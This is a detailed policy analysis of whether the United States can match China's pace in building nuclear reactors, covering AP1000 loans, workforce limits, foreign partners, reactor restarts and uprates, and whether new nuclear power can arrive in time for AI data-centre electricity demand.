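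South Korea already has the factories. Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, reports that an American official told reporters in Seoul in October that Korean companies were "almost mandatory" partners in the US expansion. The best argument for ordering early is that Poland, South Korea and other countries will want vessels from the same few plants, which could create a queue.

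Crews are harder to import. Five sites as busy as Vogtle was at its peak would need about 45,000 workers at once. Order 14302 directed the labour and education departments to expand nuclear apprenticeships, and the Breakthrough Institute suggests retraining people from other heavy industries. Inexperience caused the longest delay in Shirvan's estimates, so it is the most valuable problem to fix, at least in theory.

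Training works only if jobs are available when workers qualify. A welder who qualifies in 2027 for a reactor that starts in 2030 will take other work, and data-centre builders are hiring the same electricians. Even Vogtle, where the two reactors are side by side, couldn't keep its electricians when work moved from one to the other. Staggering the five sites by about a year would let crews move between them, but it would make the 2030 deadline harder to meet.

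### Who pays, and who profits?

Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the Energy Department has the authority to make the loans but thinks the government shouldn't be so involved in the electricity business. He would remove state barriers and "let companies build the power plants that pass the market test". He predicts that the next administration will use the same powers to favour other energy sources.

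The best reply to Fisher is that the market test is unfair to the first builder, because later builders use what it learned without paying for it. This justifies government help for the first few reactors, but not for later ones. If the tenth AP1000 still needs a subsidy, Fisher was right about the economics.

The federal government has tried a package like this before. After 2005, reactor owners could get loan guarantees, tax credits and delay insurance, and Vogtle received about $12 billion in guarantees. The cheap loans saved its customers some interest but did not stop the overruns. Unlike in 2009, buyers now have a finished AP1000 design, and two American reactors have been built to it.

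The charge of favouring one company is harder to answer. Westinghouse would supply all ten reactors in the loan programme and own half of each joint company that buys the parts, so it would be both seller and buyer. The government would set the loan terms, regulate the reactors and later collect a share of Westinghouse's profits. This would be a conflict of interest even if every official behaved well, because an NRC engineer who found a fault in the AP1000 would be costing the Treasury money.

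Westinghouse's supporters say the partnership will help the whole industry, or "help propel the entire U.S. nuclear enterprise forward", as Craig Piercy, who heads the American Nuclear Society, put it in a statement that Westinghouse published in *A New Partnership*. They are partly right, because BWXT and other component makers can also sell to Westinghouse's competitors, and welders can work on any reactor. A government that wants the savings from building the same reactor repeatedly has to choose a design. The AP1000 is the obvious choice because, according to the Energy Department, it is the only licensed large advanced reactor operating in the country.

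The department can choose the design and still bargain with its owner over the price. It could publish what each joint company pays for its parts and compare that with what Poland pays for the same ones. The Korean design, the APR1400, also gives the department some bargaining power, but this is limited because, under the framework, Westinghouse would receive about $2 billion in fees, work and fuel contracts for each APR1400 that its competitor builds.

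## Can the United States match China's pace?

The United States could probably match China's construction time, but not with its first new pair of reactors and not before the late 2030s. Matching China's yearly build rate would take a larger effort than any American nuclear programme so far, and no such effort has begun. China will almost certainly pass the United States in total capacity in the early 2030s, because any large American reactor not yet under construction would open too late to prevent it.

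People who say that America can't keep up may mean different things. One is that American reactors take longer to build. *China powers ahead in nuclear while US reactor ambitions stall* (Aris, 2025) compares five to six years for a Chinese reactor with ten or more for an American one. That is accurate for the past decade, but Vogtle is the only recent American example.

In *Can America Build Enough Nuclear Reactors?*, Saunders and Poneman (2026) argue that demand for power is less of an obstacle than the speed at which the industry can build reactors and enrich uranium for them. Daniel Poneman is a former deputy energy secretary who later ran the fuel company Centrus. Nye goes further and writes that China's state-owned developers have financial advantages that Western markets "cannot replicate".

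Others compare the two countries' total nuclear capacity. Damien Ma of Gavekal expects China to draw level with the United States by about 2031, Wu reports in *Driven by AI demand, China on track to pass US*. *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* (Bloomberg News, 2026) suggests that the current American push comes too late to prevent this.

### Ten to fifteen years behind in what?

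The best-known number in this debate comes from *How Innovative Is China in Nuclear Power?* (2024), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The report put China 10 to 15 years ahead of the United States, especially in fourth-generation reactors, most of which use coolants other than water, such as helium or liquid sodium. The number doesn't measure how quickly either country builds ordinary large reactors, but it is easy to misread that way. The Japan Times (2024), for example, reported it next to China's average construction time.

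ITIF's main example, a 200 MW gas-cooled plant at Shidaowan, took 11 years from the start of work in 2012 to commercial operation in December 2023, longer than either new reactor at Vogtle. China leads in advanced reactors because it started early and kept going, not because it built them fast. One expert told ITIF that the technology had been known for decades and that China simply took the steps to build it. The United States ran gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors last century, and Nye notes that Congress cancelled a promising sodium-cooled project in 1994.

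Stephen Ezell, who wrote the ITIF report, said at the time that America "can certainly catch up technologically", according to The Japan Times. ITIF doesn't seem to have revised its estimate since, and Nye repeated it in 2026.

The NRC has now permitted a gas-cooled plant at Long Mott and a sodium-cooled one at Kemmerer, and both should open in the early 2030s. If Long Mott opens in 2032, the United States will have been roughly eight to nine years behind Shidaowan. A three-year delay would put the gap back in ITIF's range, and delays are likely. *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) reports that costs are still high and some projects are in trouble. In September, World Nuclear News reported that the construction company Bechtel had stepped away from TerraPower's project.

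China has also moved more slowly than ITIF expected. In 2024 ITIF wrote that China planned to have 200 GW by 2035, but the chairman of China's industry association now expects it to reach that level in 2040. Still, China has well over 30 reactors under construction today, up from 27 when ITIF published its report.

### Could an American reactor take six years?

Shirvan estimates that the next pair of AP1000s will take 80 months, which is within China's usual five to seven years. That estimate assumes that the builders avoid most of Vogtle's problems, so it is better read as a good outcome than as a likely one. According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026), the NRC has renewed the AP1000's certification and updated it with lessons from experience. That should mean fewer licence amendments, which were one of the main causes of delay at Vogtle.

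Later pairs should be faster. If builders save 7% with each doubling of experience, as in the older American data, and the first pair takes 80 months, the fifth would take about 68, only six more than Zhangzhou 2. If the first pair takes ten years, as Vogtle did, the fifth would take about 101 months. The time taken to build the first pair therefore matters much more than how quickly builders learn afterwards.

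This calculation also assumes that one firm builds all five pairs and that each crew learns from the one before. If all ten reactors start within a year or two of each other, the later crews will repeat many of the earlier crews' mistakes, because nobody will have found them yet. The government's goal of having ten reactors under construction by 2030 therefore works against its hope of building each one quickly.

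The best evidence for optimism is that China's second series of AP1000-type reactors is on course to take little more than half as long to build as the first. The next American builders will also start with a finished design, but they won't have Chinese crews or suppliers.

### How many reactors a year?

Ten AP1000s started by 2030 would add about 11 GW in the mid-2030s, or 3.7 GW a year if they opened over three years. China added 27.3 GW in the decade to May 2026, or about 2.7 GW a year, according to EIA figures reported by ANS. So for three years the United States would outpace China's average for the past decade. But China now starts six to nine reactors a year, which should add roughly 7 to 10 GW a year by the mid-2030s.

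China also generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, so the United States would need to start 2.5 reactors a year to match China's average of six in proportion to electricity generation. Meeting the official goal by starting ten reactors from 2027 through 2030 would achieve that rate, at least for those four years.

Matching China's six reactor starts a year would be much harder. If each reactor took seven years, American companies would have 42 under construction at once, at 21 two-reactor sites. Even with half of Vogtle's peak workforce at each site, they would need about 95,000 workers.

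Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky told a House hearing in June that the country should return to "six new reactors a year or more", ANS reported. President Trump's goal of 400 GW by 2050 would require more than twice that rate. The country has about 100 GW now, so it would have to add 300 GW, or 15 GW a year if new plants opened steadily from 2030. That is between 13 and 14 AP1000s a year.

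No new large reactor will open in 2030, so the real rate would have to be higher. The table starts from 100 GW and assumes that no existing reactor closes and, optimistically, that ten AP1000s open by the end of 2035.

| What opens after the first ten AP1000s | New capacity per year from 2036 | US total in 2040 | US total in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 111 GW | 111 GW |
| China's average for the past decade | 2.7 GW | 125 GW | 152 GW |
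| The old American average | 5.7 GW | 140 GW | 197 GW |
| Enough to reach 400 GW by 2050 | 19.3 GW | 207 GW | 400 GW |

Only the last row matches the 200 GW that China's industry expects to have in 2040. Reaching that would mean building between 17 and 18 AP1000s a year. If each took six years to build, about 105 would be under construction at any time, about 40% more reactors than the world is building today.

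Keeping the old reactors open matters almost as much as building new ones. All but about eight of today's American reactors opened before 1990, so they will turn 60 before 2050. The NRC can let them run to 80. If their owners closed them at 60 instead, the country would need to add about 25 GW a year from 2036 to reach the goal.

Small reactors could help if factories can mass-produce them as they do aircraft. But adding 15 GW a year would take 50 reactors a year of the size TVA plans at Clinch River, and no American company has finished one yet. For now, the 400 GW goal is best understood as an aspiration.

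### When China passes the United States

China is likely to have between 95 and 104 GW of nuclear capacity at the end of 2030. American reactors had a gross capacity of 102.5 GW in 2025, and Trump's Executive Order 14302 set a goal of adding 5 GW by 2030 through uprates, which raise the output of existing reactors. If the United States meets that goal and reopens a couple of reactors, it might reach 110 GW, which China would pass a year or so after 2030.

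Ma's forecast therefore looks about right, and Nye's suggestion that China could be ahead before 2030 looks a little early. This version of the claim is nearly certain to come true, but it is the least informative about pace, because utilities built most of the American total before 1990. That total would still be high if the country never built another reactor.

### Has anyone recovered this fast before?

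| Build-out | Years in which reactors opened | Capacity added | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 years, mainly the 1970s and 1980s | 80 GW | 5.7 GW |
| France | 1977 to 1993 | 57 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Barakah, United Arab Emirates | 2020 to 2024 | 5.4 GW | 1.5 GW |

In its first build-out, the United States added about 6 GW of nuclear capacity a year almost from the start, going from about 7 GW in 1970 to about 37 GW in 1975. It kept up nearly that pace in the 1980s, when many reactors took ten years or more to build.

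Most of those reactors had opened by 1990, and the people who built them have largely retired, though Guthrie described the boom as recent history. Four American companies sold large reactors then, and electricity demand had been doubling about every ten years. Demand is growing again today, but far more slowly. Couture and van de Wiel report that 75 American plants started between 1966 and 1977 cost between 2.1 and 3.8 times their original estimates, after inflation. Utilities could pass much of that cost on to their customers, but state regulators are unlikely to allow this again on the same scale.

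France is the better precedent for a government that wants to move fast. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large nuclear expansion in March 1974, after the oil crisis. Within a year, crews had poured first concrete for at least four reactors, and the first of them joined the grid in March 1980. By 1993 France had connected 54 reactors. It had about a sixth of America's present population, so the same effort per person would give the United States more than 20 GW a year. That is above even the 19.3 GW in the table, so the 400 GW goal isn't physically absurd.

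But France had one state-owned utility, which bought one basic design, licensed from Westinghouse, from one main reactor builder. It had begun its first reactors of that kind in 1971, so its crews already had some experience. The United States today has the design but lacks a single buyer and experienced crews. Eighteen months after Trump signed his orders, no American crew had poured concrete for a large reactor. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) suggests narrowing the range of reactor designs so that repetition can lower costs. That would copy part of the French approach without creating a national utility.

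Barakah is probably the closest precedent for the next American projects, because the United Arab Emirates, like the United States, lacked experienced crews and hired a foreign company that had them. The Emirates chose the Korean builders in December 2009 and got their first nuclear electricity in August 2020, ten years and eight months later. If the deal that the United States and South Korea announced in September 2026 went at the same speed, its first reactor would join the grid in 2037. However, the United States currently lacks the Emirates' largely migrant workforce and a government ready to pay.

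### How much could allies build?

South Korea has 26 reactors in operation and more than 1,200 companies in its nuclear supply chain, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). In late 2015, Korean companies had eight APR1400s under construction at once, four at home and four at Barakah. The new framework also covers eight reactors, so Korean companies should be able to handle that many.

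Their speed is less reassuring, since those eight reactors took 7 to 10.5 years each, and the slowest took about as long as Vogtle. The latest Korean reactor took nine years (Patel, 2026, *Saeul 3’s Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation*). National policy changed during construction, and the builders had to strengthen the plant to meet newer safety requirements. Korea's reputation for finishing in about five years comes mostly from older, smaller designs.

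The framework also makes limited use of the design Korean builders know best, the APR1400. Westinghouse has a legal settlement with the Korean companies over the reactor's technology, and the deal includes a one-time waiver for up to two APR1400s in the United States, World Nuclear News reports. The other six reactors would be AP1000s, and no Korean company has managed the construction of one.

Korean newspapers have mentioned 2028 as a target for the eight-reactor project. *2028년까지 속도 낸다"···1천200억달러 미국 원전 8기, K-원전 기회 잡나* (김, 2026) gives that year but adds that the partners still have to choose sites, get licences and sign construction contracts. The target can't sensibly mean finished reactors, since even pouring the first concrete in 2028 would be quick.

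Two Korean companies, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power and the builder Samsung C&T, also agreed to take part in Fermi America's planned 11 GW complex in Texas, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean companies in US agreements*. Japan could supply money and heavy forgings, but it hasn't finished a reactor since 2009. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government would spend Japanese and Korean trade funds on nuclear power first and split the cash flow equally, Power Technology reported.

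Until recently, American law made it hard for foreign companies to own reactors they helped build. The NRC couldn't license a reactor to a company it knew was "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) explains that this rule ended the French utility EDF's plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after its American partner left. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* argues that the NRC's near-total ban on majority foreign ownership held back investment.

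Congress relaxed the ban on foreign ownership of reactors through the ADVANCE Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) added the change to the agency's regulations, effective 7 July. Companies from 37 countries, including South Korea, Japan and France, can now own an American reactor outright, unless sanctions exclude them. The NRC must still find that each licence wouldn't harm national security. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the NRC hasn't settled how it will treat owners that have some investors from other countries.

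This helps foreign investment more than construction, because foreign companies could already supply parts or work as contractors. China isn't among the 37 countries, although its companies have by far the most experience building AP1000-type reactors in recent years. Workers are another limit. In September 2025, immigration agents detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery factory under construction in Georgia. A Korean builder will want firm promises about visas before it sends its best supervisors.

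### Who has the better case?

Optimists can point out that the United States is richer than France was in 1974 and now has two working AP1000s to copy. Builders could also put several reactors on one site to keep experienced crews together. *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (Patel, 2026) describes a start-up's proposal to do this with up to six AP1000s in Lewis County, Kentucky. If construction began on one reactor a year, a welder could work there for more than a decade. The campus is still only a proposal, but projects like it could shorten construction times.

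The American record supports the pessimists. After the last wave of enthusiasm for nuclear power, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and owners finished two. At that rate, a plan for ten would produce one or two. Nye writes that no Chinese project has ever been cancelled after the State Council authorised it. Abrajano (2026), in *America's nuclear resurgence requires more than new reactors*, supports the new reactors but calls finding the fuel, workers and industrial capacity for them "the harder part". A fleet four times as large would need about four times as much enriched uranium, while the United States is trying to stop buying it from Russia.

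The optimists have the better case on construction time, because China has shown that a second attempt at this design can go much faster. The pessimists have the better case on build rate, because it depends on many separate companies deciding to order, and so far they have mostly signed letters of intent. Government money and rising demand make the old rate of two in 14 too low an estimate, but two to four reactors under construction at the end of 2030 still seems more likely than ten.

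### What would settle it?

| Sign | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's $10 billion advance | Paid by early 2027 | Still under negotiation in 2028 |
| Licence applications for most of the ten reactors | By late 2027 | After 2028 |
| First concrete | First site by 2029, all ten reactors by the end of 2030 | Four reactors or fewer by the end of 2030 |
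| Pressure vessel in place at the first site | Within 30 months of first concrete | After 40 months or more |
| Second pair of reactors | At least a year faster than the first | About the same, or slower |

The licence applications will be the first test. A company that wants to pour first concrete by the end of 2030 has to apply by about August 2027. That allows a month or two for the NRC to accept the application, 25 months for its decision, and another 13 months from the decision to first concrete, as at Vogtle. An owner that kept an unused AP1000 licence from the last decade could wait longer.

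In late 2025 Santee Cooper chose Brookfield to explore finishing the two abandoned reactors at V.C. Summer. If work resumed, the government could immediately count both as under construction. That early success could be misleading, because crews poured concrete for them in 2013 and the project would show little about how fast Americans can build a reactor from scratch.

How long crews take to install the pressure vessel should give a good indication by about 2031 of whether the United States can match China's pace. Chinese crews now take about 18 months to reach that step, compared with 44 at Vogtle. Learning will take longer to measure. If construction time falls by 7% with each doubling of the number of reactors built, the second pair would take only about six months less than the first, and a single bad winter or faulty pump could hide that saving. A saving of a year or more would be much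 harder to attribute to luck, especially if the same crews had built both pairs.

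## Can new reactors arrive in time to matter for AI?

Reactors ordered now will start up too late to power the AI data centres opening this decade. The ten AP1000s in the Energy Department's loan programme would start up in the mid-2030s, while a large data centre takes a few years to build. Reopening closed reactors and raising the output of running ones can add some nuclear power sooner, but gas will add much more. If AI's demand for electricity keeps growing after 2035, new reactors could help a lot, though they probably won't determine whether the United States or China leads in AI.

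### Demand comes first

In its latest annual outlook, published in November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, double what they use now (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they aren't yet in force, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

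Earlier in the year, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* had projected 950 TWh, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA thought equipment shortages made much faster growth less likely before 2030, but that growth could be faster after that. In *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), BloombergNEF expects demand to quadruple by 2035, to 7% of the world's electricity.

An AP1000 that runs 90% of the time produces about 8.7 TWh a year. Meeting the IEA's projected growth to 2030 with these reactors alone would take nearly 60 of them.

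American demand may grow faster still. The Associated Press reported government estimates that data centres used 4% to 5% of the country's electricity in 2024 and that their share could nearly triple by 2028. That would add roughly 350 TWh a year, about as much as 40 AP1000s produce. The forecast is high, but even a third of that increase would be more than the ten planned AP1000s could supply.

The table compares these forecasts with the dates American owners and officials have announced for nuclear power. Many of those dates will probably slip.

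| Date | Demand from data centres | Planned US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | | Crane reopens (0.8 GW) |
| 2028 | Share of US electricity up to nearly three times that of 2024 | First 1 MW reactors on Army bases |
| 2029 | | Duane Arnold reopens (0.6 GW) |
| 2030 | About 1,000 TWh worldwide | Up to 5 GW of uprates; ten AP1000s under construction |
| Early 2030s | | Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott (1 GW in total) |
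| Mid-2030s | About four times today's use worldwide | Ten AP1000s begin to open (11 GW in total) |

Epoch AI's satellite estimates suggest that most gigawatt-scale AI sites take one to four years from land clearing to their first gigawatt. The IEA also tracks these sites by satellite and found that the capacity of data centres designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months.

The Energy Department announced its AP1000 loans in June 2026. A two-year data-centre project started that month would be finished in mid-2028, about seven years before the first of those reactors. Companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years, so the data centre's first chips would be due for replacement before the reactor produced any power.

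Even at Chinese speed, a reactor started now would be too late for data centres that open before 2030. China has just started building Haiyang 5, which probably won't join the grid before the end of 2031. Cutting construction time from ten years to six would therefore make little difference to those data centres.

### Are small reactors quicker?

In principle, a small modular reactor should be quicker to build because it needs less concrete and piping, and more of it can be made in a factory. The best current test is China's Linglong One, which China National Nuclear Corporation began building at Changjiang, on Hainan island, in July 2021 and planned to finish in 58 months. World Nuclear News' *Chinese SMR completes non-nuclear steam start up test* (2026) reports that the turbine passed a test with non-nuclear steam on 23 December 2025. Nearly nine months later, the reactor was still in pre-commissioning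 tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Third unit at Changjiang site commissioned* (2026).

Changjiang 3, a large Hualong One reactor, overtook the small Linglong One at the same site. Builders poured its first concrete in March 2021, four months before they started building the Linglong One. Changjiang 3 reached criticality on 10 July 2026, joined the grid on 1 August and entered commercial operation in September. It produces nearly ten times as much power as the Linglong One, whose gross output is 125 MW.

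The comparison is a little unfair, because the Linglong One is the first of its kind and Chinese crews had already built several Hualong Ones. Fangchenggang 3, one of the earliest Hualong Ones, took just over seven years, and the Linglong One could still take less time than that. But a utility that orders a small reactor today will also be buying one of the first of its kind. The Linglong One needs the same sequence of tests as a large reactor, and a faulty pump or valve can delay a small plant for just as long.

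The savings from small reactors are supposed to come after a factory has made dozens of identical units, but no company has reached that stage. Russia's floating plant, with two 35 MW reactors, took more than 12 years to build, and China's small gas-cooled plant at Shidaowan took more than a decade.

In the United States, the plants at Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott, which have new NRC construction permits, should open in the early 2030s. Together they would produce 965 MW, less than the New Carlisle AI campus alone could draw, and Long Mott's share is for a chemical factory. Kairos Power, a start-up with a contract to supply Google, aims to have a 50 MW reactor running in Tennessee in 2030. Ontario's state-owned power company plans to finish a 300 MW BWRX-300 at Darlington by the end of 2030. If it does, TVA will have a working example of the design it wants to build at Clinch River.

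Some planned reactors will never be built. NuScale, the first American company with an approved small reactor design, planned a 462 MW plant in Idaho for a group of Utah utilities. NuScale and the utilities cancelled it in 2023 after the expected price of its power rose by more than half.

### Reopening and upgrading old reactors

The quickest way to add a large amount of nuclear power is to reopen a plant that closed recently. The reactor, turbine hall and grid connection are already there, so the owner mainly has to inspect and repair the plant, hire operators and get the NRC's permission to load fuel.

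| Plant | Output | Planned restart | Main buyer | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 0.8 GW | End of 2025, which the owner missed | Rural electricity cooperatives | Federal loan guarantee of $1.5 billion; $300 million from the state |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 0.8 GW | 2027 | Microsoft, for 20 years | Federal loan of $1 billion |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 0.6 GW | Early 2029 | Google, for 25 years | No federal loan announced with the Google deal |

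Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, where another reactor partly melted down in 1979. Its owner, Constellation, closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. A windstorm wrecked the cooling towers at Duane Arnold in 2020, a few months before the plant was due to close. Holtec bought Palisades to dismantle it, then decided to reopen it instead. Reopened plants can also run into trouble, as Palisades did when hundreds of tubes in its steam generators needed repair.

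Restarting the three closed plants would add about 2.2 GW, as much as two AP1000s, at least six years before the first planned AP1000 comes online. Few other closed reactors could be restarted, because owners have dismantled most of them or let them decay too far.

Uprates could add more capacity. By measuring the flow of water more precisely, owners can run closer to the licensed limit, which typically adds less than 2% to a reactor's output. They can also install larger turbines and pumps and change the fuel, which can add up to 20%. The NRC has to approve each change, and crews do most of the work while the reactor is shut for refuelling, so a big uprate usually takes several years.

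In October 2026 the Energy Department offered Constellation a conditional loan of $5 billion for uprates at 15 reactors in three states, according to Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*. Constellation had earlier budgeted $800 million for 135 MW of uprates at its Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois, or about $5,900 per kilowatt. At that price, $5 billion would add roughly 850 MW. The uprates would cost less per kilowatt than the $8,300 that Shirvan expects for the next AP1000s, and they don't require a new site or a crew that has built a reactor before.

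If all three plants reopen and the country meets President Trump's goal of 5 GW of uprates by 2030, nuclear power would supply about 57 TWh more a year. That is about a sixth of the growth in American data centres' electricity use to 2028 under the high forecast.

### Which contracts add power?

Technology companies have agreed to buy much more nuclear power than they have caused anyone to build. When a company buys power from a reactor that would have run anyway, it takes electricity that other customers were using. Those customers then have to get theirs from another plant, often one that burns gas.

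| Contract | Power that already existed | Power added |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna (Pennsylvania) | 1.9 GW | None |
| Meta, Clinton (Illinois) | 1.1 GW | 0.03 GW from an uprate |
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse, with uprates there and at Beaver Valley (Ohio and Pennsylvania) | 2.2 GW | 0.4 GW from uprates |
| Microsoft, Crane | None | 0.8 GW |
| Google, Duane Arnold | None | 0.6 GW |

Only about 1.9 GW of the 7 GW in these contracts is new. The rest can still benefit the buyer, who gets a stable price and can say its power is carbon-free.

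Clinton is harder to classify. Its owner nearly closed it in 2017, and the state subsidy that kept it open ends in 2027, when Meta's payments begin. If the plant would otherwise have closed, Meta's contract preserves 1.1 GW of capacity. But existing reactors can also claim a federal tax credit until 2032, and electricity prices have risen since 2017, so Clinton might well have stayed open without Meta.

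Amazon first planned to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, bypassing the public grid. In 2024 federal regulators rejected an expansion of that arrangement, partly out of concern that other customers would have to pay more. Under the 2025 contract, Amazon gets its electricity through the grid and pays the usual charges for using it.

Contracts for reactors that don't exist yet would add power if the reactors are built. Google has agreed to buy up to 500 MW from Kairos by 2035. Amazon has invested in X-energy, which designed Long Mott's reactors, and hopes for more than 5 GW by 2039. Meta has agreements with TerraPower and Oklo. These contracts help start-ups find a first buyer and sometimes provide cash, but they don't usually oblige the technology company to pay for a reactor that never runs.

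### What data centres use instead

Gas is the main alternative in the United States. Kitson reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030. Many developers can't get a grid connection soon enough, so they plan to build gas plants on site. By the IEA's count, around a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. The IEA estimates that the plant has to be 30% to 70% larger than the demand it serves, which would mean 1.6 to 2.1 GW of gas for New Carlisle's 1.24 GW. The agency thinks on-site gas could power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Even 15 GW is more than the ten AP1000s would supply, and it would be available at least five years sooner.

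A backlog of turbine orders can also delay gas power. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers have sold much of what they can make for the next few years. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is always faster for large sites. Some developers use smaller turbines and engines, which arrive sooner but burn more fuel per unit of electricity.

Gas also pollutes. BloombergNEF estimates that if companies built and ran every gas plant they have announced for American data centres, emissions would rise by the equivalent of 10% of the US power sector's 2025 total. Many owners say the plants are temporary, but BloombergNEF warns that once they have paid for a plant, they may find it cheaper to keep running it.

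Solar farms are quick to build, but one that runs a data centre by itself has to be enormous. A 1 GW data centre uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. In a sunny place, 1 GW of panels might produce 6 of those, so the owner would need at least 4 GW of panels, covering roughly 100 square kilometres, and enough batteries to get through the night. The data centre would still need another source of power during a week of cloud. BloombergNEF says renewables have played an "extremely limited role" in on-site power because they need more land than gas and the owner can't turn them up on demand.

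Solar and batteries work better as part of a grid, where wind farms and gas plants can cover the gaps. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth sudden changes in their own demand. One operator recently signed a deal for a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous record.

The cheapest option may be for data centres to use less power at peak times. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year and run short only when demand is highest, such as on hot summer evenings. A data centre gets power sooner if it agrees to cut its demand at those times, an arrangement called a non-firm connection. A site that gave up half its power for 100 hours a year would lose only 0.6% of its annual electricity. During those hours, it could use its own batteries or generators, or delay some of its computing.

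The lead times below are rough, and run from a firm decision to the first power.

| Option | Lead time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Non-firm grid connection | Months to 2 years | Grid rules and operators' willingness to cut demand |
| Small gas turbines or engines on site | 1 to 3 years | Equipment, air permits and gas pipelines |
| Solar with batteries | 1 to 3 years | Land and, for most projects, a grid connection |
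| Large gas plant | 3 to 6 years | Turbines |
| Reopened reactor | 3 to 5 years | Hardly any suitable plants left |
| Uprate | 3 to 6 years | NRC review and refuelling schedules |
| New AP1000 | 9 years or more | Buyers, experienced crews and finance |

An AP1000 usually needs a grid connection too, and often new transmission lines, so reforming how grids connect large customers and power plants would help nearly every option in the table. BloombergNEF's report on data centres is mostly about such reforms, including rules that remove speculative projects from the queue and faster connections for companies that bring their own power plants. These reforms will probably help AI more before 2030 than any change to reactor licensing.

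### Is China short of electricity or chips?

China has more electricity than the United States, but reactors supply only about 5% of it. This matters because people who worry about China's reactors often assume that the country with more electricity will have more computing power. The more than 300 GW of solar that China added in 2025 should produce about 350 TWh a year, while ten large reactors, about as many as the State Council approves in a year, would produce about 90 TWh. Coal also matters more to AI than reactors do, since Kitson reports that the IEA expects it to supply nearly half of the power for Chinese AI data centres.

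Chinese electricity demand should grow by 5.5% in 2026, compared with nearly 2% in the United States, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). China uses over 10,000 TWh a year, so this growth would add around 570 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

Data centres in China will use 774 TWh in 2030, nearly four times as much as now, according to a much-repeated industry forecast covered in China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's total of 1,000 TWh for data centres worldwide, so the forecast is probably too high or counts more kinds of facility. Even if it is right, the increase by 2030 would be about the same as one year's growth in China's total electricity demand.

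Chinese AI companies have much more trouble getting chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Epoch AI concluded that energy wasn't the problem. Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American competitor Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing for each unit of energy.

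The site's details, from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, support that conclusion. Horinger's computing hardware is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws 170 MW. Including the buildings, it cost $6.4 billion. The hardware uses 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than a real H100 and its share of a server need, even though the H100 dates from 2022. China can partly make up for inefficient chips with extra electricity, but only if it has enough chips. As with Epoch's other estimates, the numbers could be far off for a single site.

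Power is also a small part of a data centre's cost in China. The two new Hualong Ones at Changjiang have a budget of $5.9 billion for 2.4 GW. At that rate, enough reactor capacity to run the Horinger data centre, plus a fifth more for cooling, would cost about $500 million, or 8% of what the data centre cost. At Shirvan's estimated cost for the next AP1000s, the same capacity would cost about $1.7 billion.

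This is also why American companies pay so much for power that arrives early. A $6.4 billion data centre probably loses about $1 billion in value each year it stands idle, because its chips are going out of date. Waiting two extra years for a reactor would cost the owner more than the reactor capacity.

The United States has the opposite problem from China. Nvidia can supply American companies with far more chips than China can make, but the grid often can't connect the data centres in time. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counts 93 large AI data centres worldwide with about 50 GW of projected capacity, and says the real bottleneck is the grid, not chips. But the grid isn't the only bottleneck, even in the United States. The IEA also describes a shortage of the memory that AI chips need, which it expects to last at least until the end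 of 2027.

### What if China gets more chips?

China's chip shortage may not last, but Huawei is catching up very slowly. Its output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei hopes a stacked chip design will improve performance, but the first chip to use it isn't due until 2030.

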